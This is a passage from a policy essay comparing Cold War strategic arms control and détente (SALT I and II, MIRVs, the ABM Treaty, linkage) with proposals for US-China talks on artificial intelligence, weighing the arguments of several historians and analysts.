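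Sullivan's essay also gives two of Kissinger and Allison's reasons for caution: private companies are developing AI, and a rival cannot count it. Their third reason is that AI is moving too fast for negotiations that take decades, as they did in the Cold War. They argue that restraints have to come before armed forces build AI into their defences.

Kissinger and Allison dismiss more drastic ideas, such as Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development and others' calls for abolition or a global controlling body. In their view, these repeat nuclear proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up some sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it.

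Mike Lyons, an American combat veteran and commentator, made a blunter version of the comparison in May 2026, on the day of the Beijing summit. In RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), he called for "SALT for the algorithm age". He wanted the two presidents to put the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons in writing and make it verifiable, and then have cabinet officials work on red lines for military AI before the end of the year. He agreed with readers who think Beijing untrustworthy but argued that this doesn't matter, because SALT "didn't require trust", only a shared belief that having no agreement was worse than having an imperfect one.

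### From an American lead to parity

The Soviet Union turned down the first American offer, a 1964 proposal by President Lyndon Johnson's administration to freeze strategic weapons, which would have locked in a large American lead. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American records to trace what followed. In 1966 the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow. Johnson did not want to pay for an American equivalent, so he pressed for talks on offensive and defensive weapons together. He met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but made no progress.

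According to Kieninger, the Soviet leaders wanted parity before they negotiated, and they were building missiles quickly. In late 1966 American planners expected them to have at most about 550 long-range land-based missiles by the middle of 1968, against 1,054 American ones. By May 1972 the Soviet total was about 1,600, counting silos under construction, while the American total was still 1,054. Johnson came close to opening talks in 1968, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and he left office before any talks began.

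Nixon had promised voters a return to superiority, and at first he tied the opening of talks to Soviet help over Vietnam. The negotiators met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Gerard Smith, head of the American delegation and of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, opened by saying that arms limits were in both countries' interest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019).

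By then Nixon had less to bargain with than he wanted. He planned a 12-site missile defence called Safeguard, but in August 1969 the Senate kept its funding only because the vice president broke a tie. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains that the vote was an early sign of how hard it would be to launch any new nuclear programme in answer to the Soviet one as the public turned against the Vietnam War. The talks then stalled. Moscow wanted to restrict missile defences because American technology was better, while Washington wanted to restrict missile building because the Soviet Union was doing it faster. In private meetings that bypassed Smith's delegation, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed to pair a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon announced the deal on 20 May 1971.

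### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no expiry date. It allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 launchers each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. If one side could shield its whole country, it might think it could strike first and survive the reply, and the other side might feel it had to strike before the shield was ready. Both governments therefore gave up nationwide defences and left their own populations exposed, so that neither would have a reason to start a war.

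The five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons set no number for land-based missiles, but banned work on new silos after 1 July 1972 and let each side finish those it had already begun. Counts of the Soviet silos vary slightly. These are the usual figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
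| Most submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |

Scrapping an old launcher to build a new one at sea left the total unchanged, so the Soviet Union could keep about 650 more launchers than the United States. The White House expected this to look bad. One official warned that ordinary Americans would not accept the explanation that the Soviets had been building missiles and the United States had not. They would ask, he wrote, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". The explanation was fair, though. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appears to be an American briefing paper from that month, estimated that without a freeze the Soviet navy could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines in five years. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978, and the United States had no plans to build the launchers it was giving up.

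It had other advantages. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more, and the word "warhead" does not appear in the articles that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, as long as they did not make the silos much larger.

Lyons is right that these terms required little trust. Satellites could check compliance, and each government could raise complaints in a standing commission or withdraw at six months' notice if it judged its "supreme interests" to be in danger. He is less convincing when he asks for AI rules with "the same rigor we once used for warhead counts", because warhead counts and on-site inspectors came with START in 1991, not with SALT I.

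### The warheads

The two governments might have agreed to broader limits if they had moved sooner. Johnson had approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, since a cluster of warheads could overwhelm the interceptors around Moscow. The first test took place in August 1968. That summer American intelligence had concluded that it could detect such flight tests. Since satellites could not count the warheads on a missile in service, a ban would be easy to check only before testing was complete.

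In the spring of 1969, Smith proposed that the two countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. By June the United States had tested MIRVs on its Minuteman missiles in seven flights and scheduled 21 more for the next 12 months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". Nixon would not let Smith put the proposal to the Soviet delegation.

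Congress kept asking for a ban on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and in April 1970 the White House offered one. It would have stopped testing and deployment, and it required inspectors on Soviet territory, although Kissinger's science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without them. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspectors so that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet counter-offer would have stopped production and deployment but allowed testing. Each proposal favored the side that made it, because the United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviet Union had not begun. The first Minuteman III, with three warheads, went on alert on 19 August 1970.

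Under a freeze on launchers, the United States could still add warheads by putting several on each missile. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran 1997) lists the missiles year by year. The United States had 1,054 silos, almost all of them holding a missile with a single warhead. By July 1975 the Air Force had put a Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, in 550 of them. With one warhead in each of the other 504 silos, the total was 2,154, roughly double the earlier number, and the Air Force had built no new silos. The navy refitted 31 of its 41 missile submarines, with 16 tubes each, to carry the Poseidon missile. According to the Naval Submarine League, a Poseidon could hold ten warheads, so the 496 missiles on these submarines could carry 4,960.

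The actual totals followed the same path. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these numbers of American missile warheads, which run a little above what the missiles carried on a given day:

| Year | On land | On submarines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,306 | 1,630 | 2,936 |
| 1972 | 1,726 | 3,276 | 5,002 |
| 1975 | 2,251 | 4,771 | 7,022 |
| 1977 | 2,251 | 5,477 | 7,728 |
| 1980 | 2,251 | 5,309 | 7,560 |

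The submarine figure for 1970 is high because many older missiles already carried three warheads aimed at a single target. Even so, the total number of warheads grew by more than half during the five years of the Interim Agreement, while the number of launchers stayed at about 1,710. The ABM Treaty of 1972 also removed the original reason for MIRVs by capping the defences they were meant to overwhelm.

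In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the Americans had a significant advantage, and that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union built MIRVs of its own. Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs the next summer, and the first missiles carrying them entered service in 1974. Norris and Cochran estimate that Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 7,488 in 1980. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, came to carry up to ten warheads, so the 308 in place could carry 3,080, more than the whole American land-based missile force carried.

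Those numbers frightened American planners because MIRVs on land rewarded whichever side fired first, the danger the ABM Treaty was supposed to reduce. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys and ends up worse off. If every missile carries ten, a single missile can destroy five.

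Within a year, in April 1973, Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States already had land-based missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

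The damage was smaller than people feared at the time. Some American estimates had predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Norris and Cochran's figure for 1985 is just under 10,000, including those on submarines and bombers. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) points out that the United States kept its lead in total warheads through the 1970s, and that its forces were better able to survive an attack. But the competition was still costly and left neither side much safer, which is a poor result for a policy meant to limit arms.

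A MIRV ban might not have been achievable. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks, and a country that is behind in a technology seldom wants to stop while its rival has all the knowledge from testing. Kieninger, who thinks Nixon and Kissinger made a serious mistake, acknowledges that nobody knows how Moscow would have responded to Smith's proposed freeze. A ban might also have kept Nixon from winning enough support for the agreement at home. Cameron notes that new weapons helped win over the Pentagon and conservatives to SALT I.

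### Was SALT cooperation?

Kissinger and Allison present SALT as a case of two governments learning restraint. Many people who know the history agree. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) credits the 1972 agreements with beginning to slow the arms race. The economist Thomas Schelling, a main founder of arms control theory, thought in 1985 that the 1972 agreements had been sound but that arms control had "gone off the tracks" afterwards, when negotiators kept counting weapons and ignored accuracy and the number of warheads.

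The historian John Maurer thinks much of the American government wanted something else from the start. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control, which are to get rid of weapons, to make the balance stable, and to gain an advantage over a dangerous rival. In 1969 Smith and the State Department wanted stability and would have given up missile defences entirely. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage. They accepted low limits on defences once they saw that Congress would pay for no more than two sites. When the Senate seemed ready to fund four, they sought a treaty that would give the United States four sites for every Soviet one. Later they asked for thousands of small interceptors beside American silos, with the Soviet Union held to its single site at Moscow, a proposal that even Nixon thought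 went too far.

Maurer argues that the treaty won support in Washington because the two camps were thinking about different periods. Smith's side got an immediate limit, which it took to be permanent. The Pentagon kept the right to continue research and testing, along with a clause that let the United States withdraw. It saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology was ready. The United States did withdraw, giving notice in December 2001. In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer (2022) extends the argument to SALT I as a whole. He says American leaders' main purpose was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

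Cameron accepts a good deal of this but doubts that either stability or advantage explains enough. He thinks both superpowers were trying to preserve a world they dominated. They worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to poorer countries, and restless allies and voters. Nixon wanted an arms agreement in 1971 partly because he needed a success before the next election. New American weapons also reassured allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs. If Cameron is right, the MIRVs that Schelling deplored helped hold the wider arrangement together.

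The documents partly support each historian. Nixon told Kissinger a few weeks before the Moscow summit that he could not care less about SALT. Kissinger, in a memo of May 1969, hoped for a deal that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The outcome was mixed too. The ABM Treaty did what Smith wanted for almost 30 years, whatever Laird intended, while the Interim Agreement moved the race from launchers to warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *SALT I, Fifty Years On* makes much the same distinction, describing the Interim Agreement as "riddled with loopholes" and saying that the ABM Treaty "mandated reality". Almost all of this evidence concerns American motives. Maurer notes that the record of Soviet thinking is thin, so nobody can be sure that Moscow saw the talks as a joint search for safety.

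A week after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. The article argued that few of the people comparing AI to nuclear diplomacy seemed to have read much of the history, and that most of the comparisons had a "flattened narrative" in which the superpowers settled into a stable balance after the Cuban crisis. It drew on the historian Hal Brands to describe a much less stable period. In 1967, when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Kosygin, to forgo missile defences, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and aggression immoral. Nixon and his successors looked for ways out of parity almost as soon as they had accepted it, and Ronald Reagan attacked the idea of security through vulnerability.

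ChinaTalk also recommended an essay on SALT at 50 by Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy. The newsletter concluded from it that talks could work in the 1970s because both sides could already destroy each other and knew it. AI has not reached a comparable plateau. The newsletter called the idea that either country would voluntarily restrain itself before then "absurd", but saw value in talks that made each side's work less mysterious.

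The complaint only partly fits Kissinger and Allison. They describe decades of racing and mention Reagan's hopes for a missile shield. But they present the treaties as one long sequence of growing restraint. They cite a combined total of more than 60,000 weapons without mentioning that the arsenals reached this peak in the mid-1980s, well after SALT I.

### What a participant left out

The article's largest omission is MIRVs. Kissinger and Allison write, accurately and carefully, that SALT "limited increases in missile launchers", but they don't mention that the agreement permitted a great increase in warheads or that Kissinger worked to keep it that way. He had been evasive about this before. In 1983, he wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the 1972 agreements might have brought stability if domestic turmoil had not intervened "just when technology was undermining its strategic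 premises", though he had helped decide to go ahead with that technology.

Leaving out the warheads favours cooperation because it makes arms control look more effective. A reader who knew the full history would ask what an AI agreement would fail to cover. For example, the United States and China could cap the number of chips in their largest data centres, and satellites might help them check compliance. But companies could still train better models on the same chips by improving their methods, much as the Air Force fitted three warheads into a silo built for one.

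But the MIRV episode, which the article omits, would also have supported its best argument, that restraints must come early. A MIRV ban was easiest to verify in 1969, when the weapon was still being tested. By the time Kissinger wanted limits, the United States had MIRVs and the Soviet Union would not stop until it had them too. He saw firsthand that a limit can become impossible to agree on within three or four years, and he could have used that experience to argue for limiting dangerous AI abilities before they are in general use.

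Kissinger and Allison also omit Smith's proposed freeze, and this omission favours racing. They dismiss a pause by comparing it to the 1940s plans for international ownership of atomic weapons, but the freeze would have been a much closer match. It would not have required either country to hand anything to an outside authority, and it failed inside the White House before Moscow had heard it. Their statement that no great power has forgone a threatening technology is also too strong. The ABM Treaty barred both countries from deploying nationwide missile defences. In November 1969, eight days after the talks in Helsinki opened, Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether, although the Soviet Union later built them in secret.

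Their account also omits the Soviet refusals of the 1960s. Moscow rejected a freeze while it was far behind and began serious talks when it had nearly caught up. China could reason the same way about any ceiling that preserved an American lead in AI. The superpowers overcame this difficulty in 1971 because each had something the other wanted to restrict. A similar exchange today would probably involve American export controls, which Kissinger and Allison do not mention.

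The article is right that distrustful rivals limited some weapons and that talks between leaders mattered. It is less reliable on how much the limits achieved and why governments accepted them.

### Looking for mutual vulnerability in AI

Kissinger and Allison's sequence depends on mutual vulnerability, and they never quite say what would replace it in AI. The likeliest candidate in their article is the fear of losing control to machines that "set their own objectives". If both governments believed that an advanced AI could destroy them whoever built it, they would have a strong shared reason for restraint. But hardly anyone disputed the facts behind nuclear vulnerability. Kissinger and Allison cite an American estimate that Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million people even after a successful American first strike in 1962. Nobody can give an agreed estimate of the danger from AI,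 and a government that trusts its own engineers may conclude that only the other side's systems are dangerous.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a more concrete idea in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and openly modelled it on MAD. If one country made an all-out bid to dominate the world through AI, they argue, its rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or ran out of control, so they would sabotage it first. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, each country should hesitate to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang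 think sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence more or less exists already. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of each other's work to avoid mistaken attacks.

MAIM does give each country a way to hurt the other, and it might give both a reason to negotiate. Under MAD, each side threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable. Under MAIM, each side threatens to act against a project that is still under way, so a government has to judge from outside whether a rival's training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial product. That judgment is difficult because, as Kissinger and Allison warn, AI is hard to observe. A government that guessed wrong would either miss the project it feared or attack a nuclear-armed rival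 over a commercial product.

The vulnerability may not last either, because countries and companies can bury data centres, spread training across many sites and improve their cyber defences. Nixon and Brezhnev faced a similar problem with missile defences and promised not to build nationwide ones. An equivalent promise for AI would mean leaving the largest data centres open to the other side's sabotage. But the locks, guards and network defences that keep out a foreign government are mostly the same ones that keep out thieves and terrorists. Kissinger and Allison, Sullivan and Beall all count dangerous AI in the wrong hands among the main risks that Washington and Beijing share, so an agreement that weakens protection against it would be an odd place for the two governments to start.

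## A general easing of rivalry: the case for détente and its record from 1972 to 1979

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I and a statement of how the superpowers would behave towards one another. They also agreed to cooperate on space, medicine and the environment, and promised each other more trade. This was the high point of détente, and a few writers want something like it between the United States and China because they think governments that get on better in general will find it easier to agree about AI. But narrow deals may not need better relations. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* points out that hawkish analysts who worry about AI safety like to stress that Washington reached arms agreements with Moscow without a full reconciliation. The case for détente therefore depends on whether better relations would deliver something that narrow deals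 can't.

### Three versions of the idea

The most hopeful version of this case is *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, a 2024 article by Anthony De Luca-Baratta in The National Interest. De Luca-Baratta points out that Nixon signed the missile agreements in Moscow while he was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. He concludes that the United States and China could run a joint AI safety institute modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre that Western and Soviet-bloc countries founded in 1972. Some officials feared that IIASA would help spies, but it did no secret work and, he writes, the problem never became serious. He thinks the same arrangement would suit AI safety because scientists already publish most of their research on it, and that a treaty could follow once trust had grown.

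Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes an unsentimental case for détente in *Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente* (2024). He writes that Kissinger wanted "both deterrence and coexistence" and expected Moscow to keep seeking advantages while it negotiated. In Ferguson's account, the United States could not confront the Soviet Union everywhere because it could not win in Vietnam, its economy was in trouble and its voters were bitterly divided. Détente lowered the risk of nuclear war and gave the country time to recover. Ferguson wants Washington to take the same approach to Beijing by negotiating on arms, trade, space, climate and AI, and he warns that the talks would be slow and might settle nothing.

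Two years later, Ferguson (2026) made a more urgent case in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comparing the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic's Mythos model had found ways into software that runs most of the world's servers, and China had nothing to match it. Ferguson thinks Xi might reasonably fear an American cyberattack and act first, perhaps by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. To prevent that, he wants a détente based on AI arms control, in which the two countries would work together to keep models like Mythos from spreading. Although he knows that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, he argues that China needs to discuss them now "precisely because it is behind".

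The third version is mostly about trade. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, published a book on détente in 1992 and discussed the subject in ChinaTalk's *CFR's Mike Froman on Détente 2.0 and Running a Think Tank* (2025), an interview that barely touches AI policy. He thinks economic dependence now provides some of the deterrence that nuclear weapons did. Washington can cut China off from American markets and technology, and Beijing can hold back rare earths and magnets, so neither can escalate without being hurt in return. He expects the two countries to separate in some advanced technologies and to need rules for the rest.

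Froman's view of the original détente is discouraging, though. American leaders hoped that cooperating on shared interests would give them leverage where interests clashed, an idea he calls "positive linkage". By his account, it achieved little with Moscow and not much more with Beijing in later decades. He also thinks détente lost public support because Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was exploiting it. His expectations of the May 2026 summit were modest, and in *Beyond Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit*, Froman (2026) remarked that expectations were low and that the leaders had met them.

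### Objections to a grand bargain

Scott Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favors limited AI talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published on the eve of the Beijing summit, calls a broad détente in AI "neither realistic nor desirable". It also rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on the two sides' different aims, and thinks there is more to discuss now because China has begun to invest in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a co-founder of Anthropic described as similar to his company's.

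By September, in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) was criticising enthusiasts for wanting full treaties before the two countries agree on what the worst risks are, and sceptics for thinking talks will achieve nothing unless China is desperate. He proposes a series of smaller measures on extreme risks, crises and verification tools. For instance, American experts could explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos. He expects each small agreement to build some of the trust that a bigger one would need.

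Other writers reach similar conclusions. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) puts more weight on each country improving at safety than on both agreeing to the same measures. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and wants the AI talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest.

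None of them relies much on the 1970s, but the decade is a fair test of their claims because Nixon and Kissinger tried almost exactly what Singer and Thorbecke advise against.

### What Nixon and Brezhnev promised

The statement on conduct, signed on 29 May 1972, has twelve articles (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, *Basic Principles of Relations*, 1972). Nixon and Brezhnev promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, to "always exercise restraint" and to settle their differences peacefully. They agreed that trying to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with these aims. They also promised to keep limiting arms, to promote trade and scientific exchange, and to set up joint commissions to give the effort some permanence. In the eleventh article they gave up any claim to special rights in world affairs, which was a surprising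 pledge for either superpower to make in 1972.

Nobody defined "unilateral advantage" or "restraint", and the two governments meant different things by them. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, Soviet officials drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, which left the real conflicts out of sight and made disappointment certain. In Moscow it mattered a good deal. When the Soviet specialist on America Arbatov, in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, went through the year's accords, he put the Basic Principles first and treated them as legal principles. The two governments also sent the text to the UN Security Council, in a joint letter from Malik and Bush (1972), in *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. (Bush was the future president.)

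The first article of the 1972 Basic Principles commits both countries to "peaceful coexistence". Soviet leaders had long used that phrase for a rivalry that stopped short of war but still allowed them to help revolutions abroad, and they said so publicly in 1975. Kissinger thought the clause on unilateral advantage ruled out such help, and he warned the same year that the United States would not let détente become a cover for it. Each side could cite the document in support of its position. American officials who have to respond to Xi's phrase about "strategic stability" could usefully find out beforehand what Beijing would count as a breach of it.

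In June 1973 the two governments signed another agreement, on preventing nuclear war, which cited the Basic Principles in its preamble. Détente's first serious test came four months later, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The superpowers drafted a ceasefire resolution together, but a few days later Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops unilaterally, and Washington raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

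### Linkage in practice

Nixon and Kissinger meant to tie the parts of détente together through linkage, chiefly by offering Moscow trade and technology in return for help in getting out of Vietnam. After Nixon's first meeting with Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin, in February 1969, the American diplomat Malcolm Toon judged that Soviet officials were intrigued by the prospect of negotiations but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

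Their unease turned out to be unnecessary, at least over Vietnam. Nixon opened the missile talks even though he did not get the help he wanted there. Three years later, on 8 May 1972, he announced that he was mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading, and Brezhnev still welcomed him to Moscow two weeks later. The summit that De Luca-Baratta admires went ahead because both leaders declined to link it to the war.

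Linkage worked better over Berlin. Moscow wanted a European security conference, and the NATO allies would not attend one until the Soviet Union had settled the status of West Berlin, which it did in 1971. Both subjects concerned the borders of Europe, so each side could see what it was getting in return. Deals across unrelated subjects were much harder to sustain.

Trade was the main example. In October 1972 the two governments signed a commercial agreement under which the Soviet Union would get the same tariffs as most other countries and would repay some of its wartime debts. Public opinion was already souring. That summer Soviet buyers had bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at prices subsidised by the US government, and food prices rose at home. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio proposed to withhold the lower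 tariffs from communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews, whom Moscow had begun to tax heavily for leaving. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in December 1974, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement the next month.

This was linkage too, but Congress had chosen the demand, and it concerned how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens. Kissinger had preferred to press the matter quietly. Ferguson sides with him, pointing out that Jewish emigration rose while Kissinger was in charge and fell after Jackson's campaign. It fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, but passed 50,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force, so Jackson's pressure can't fully explain the drop.

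"Chips for safety" has the same weakness as the 1972 trade agreement. A president would be offering something that Congress could take back, in return for promises in an unrelated field. The offer may also be worth little to Beijing. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist whose argument The Wire China summarises, thinks the export controls have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. If he is right about the controls, Beijing has less reason to make concessions for their removal. Beijing is also suspicious of safety talks. Thorbecke notes that a social media account tied to Chinese state television has warned that they could become another way of containing China.

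### Angola and the American backlash

Détente suffered most of its defeats in American domestic politics. When Portugal gave up Angola in November 1975, three armed movements were fighting for control, and Soviet weapons and thousands of Cuban troops helped one of them win. The Ford administration had been secretly backing the other two, but in December the Senate voted to cut off the money. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, complained that domestic quarrels had deprived him of the means both to reward Soviet moderation and to resist Soviet moves. In January 1976, he flew to Moscow to continue negotiating about missiles while the Angolan war went on.

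His critics thought this proved their point. Ronald Reagan, who was challenging President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination, called détente a "one-way street" and said that the United States had become "number two in military power". The second claim was wrong, or at least selective. Ferguson replies that in 1977 the United States still led by five to one in submarine missiles and by eleven to one in nuclear weapons carried by bombers. (The first figure must refer to warheads, since the Soviet navy had more launchers.) Détente's record in Angola was harder to defend. In March 1976 Ford banned the word détente from his campaign. A Soviet analyst who was baffled by the fuss over Angola said that Americans had "tried to sell détente like detergent", which was a good diagnosis.

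### SALT II

The missile talks went on through all this, but slowly. In 1973 the two governments had set themselves the goal of signing a permanent agreement on offensive weapons in 1974, as a text in the United Nations treaty series records. Ford and Brezhnev settled the main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. It then took almost five more years, a new American president and long arguments over cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber before Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Each side could have:

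| Weapons | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, in total | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Of these, launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Of these, launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Of these, land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 820 |

The ceilings were equal because Jackson had persuaded Congress in 1972 to insist on equality in the next agreement. The treaty also dealt with the largest gap in SALT I by freezing the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile. This limited the Soviet SS-18 to ten warheads, although it was powerful enough to carry many more. On the same day, the two leaders signed the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* (CVCE, 1979), which set guidelines for the next round of talks.

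The SALT II treaty was in trouble in the Senate before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need on the floor. In December ten members of the Armed Services Committee endorsed a report against it, and the other seven abstained. On 12 December NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month, and the invasion and Carter's response to it ended détente as a general policy. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. He also stopped most grain sales and later kept American athletes away from the Moscow Olympics.

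Although the treaty never came into force, Carter and Brezhnev each indicated that they would respect it as long as the other did. Reagan, who had called it "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign, largely followed the same policy as president. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine would have taken the United States over the ceiling of 1,200, he had an older submarine dismantled to stay within it. The Soviet Union kept 818 land-based missiles with MIRVs, two below its ceiling. From 1984 Reagan's officials accused Moscow of breaking other parts of the treaty. In November 1986, eleven months after the treaty would have expired, the United States deliberately exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles.

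The claim that the treaty was observed needs qualifying. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when Brezhnev signed, and it did not make the cut to 2,250 because the treaty never entered into force. The other ceilings were high enough to fit most of what each side already planned to build, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty as a modest step. Limits that require little change are easy to keep, so the submarine dismantled in 1985 is better evidence of restraint than the Soviet total of 818.

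### Stopping at 1972 or starting at 1979

De Luca-Baratta's history covers the summit and the founding of IIASA, then skips to the institute's research today. In between, the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had to take it over from 1982. A reader who knew this would ask what would happen to a joint AI safety institute after the first crisis over Taiwan. The omission favours the case for cooperation, but the full history also supports the proposal a little, because a private body was able to step in and the institute survived. An AI institute with universities and academies as members would probably be safer than the government-funded one he prefers.

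Christopher Chivvis, also of Carnegie, makes a general case for détente with China in ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) and is more candid about the precedent. He accepts that the diplomacy did not outlast the 1970s, but argues that it still kept the Cold War from blowing up and prepared the way for the settlements of the late 1980s. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because much else had changed by the late 1980s, including the Soviet leadership.

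Hard-liners make the opposite omission when they repeat Reagan's complaint of 1976. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* uses détente as a yardstick for softness, judging that Trump's China policy, with its sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, leans further towards accommodating Beijing than Nixon's leaned towards Moscow. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) compares Soviet conduct under arms control with Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. The US and Soviet governments kept the main SALT II ceilings for more than six years of very bad relations, without a ratified treaty, and for most of that time the American president was Reagan, the best-known enemy of détente. Leaving this out favours racing, because it suggests that limits become worthless as soon as relations go bad.

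The tariff deal and the grain sales depended on goodwill and collapsed when it ran out. The missile ceilings and the annual reviews of incidents at sea depended on it less, and they continued. This record supports Singer more than it supports those who want a détente. But Nixon and Brezhnev reached most of these agreements while relations were warm, so even the narrow ones may have needed good relations to get started. Singer and Thorbecke's approach could also insulate the AI talks only from the White House's own bargaining. In 1979 senators, with the rest of Soviet behaviour in mind, left SALT II without a vote. An exchange of testing methods would not need the Senate's consent, but a binding limit on AI probably would.

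### Whether détente bought time

Ferguson's reading fits the evidence better than either of these, especially the part about competing at lower risk. In 1970 Kissinger told a columnist that the Soviets were capable of seeking an agreement and attacking American interests at the same time. A 1971 report to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, recommended using Washington's interest in negotiations to make it accommodate Soviet interests. Neither government seems to have taken the Basic Principles at face value. The private record needs some care, because officials write their own minutes. In his foreword to the published documents, *Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger quotes Dean Acheson's rule that no drafter ever came out second best in his own memorandum. But here the American and Soviet papers support the same conclusion.

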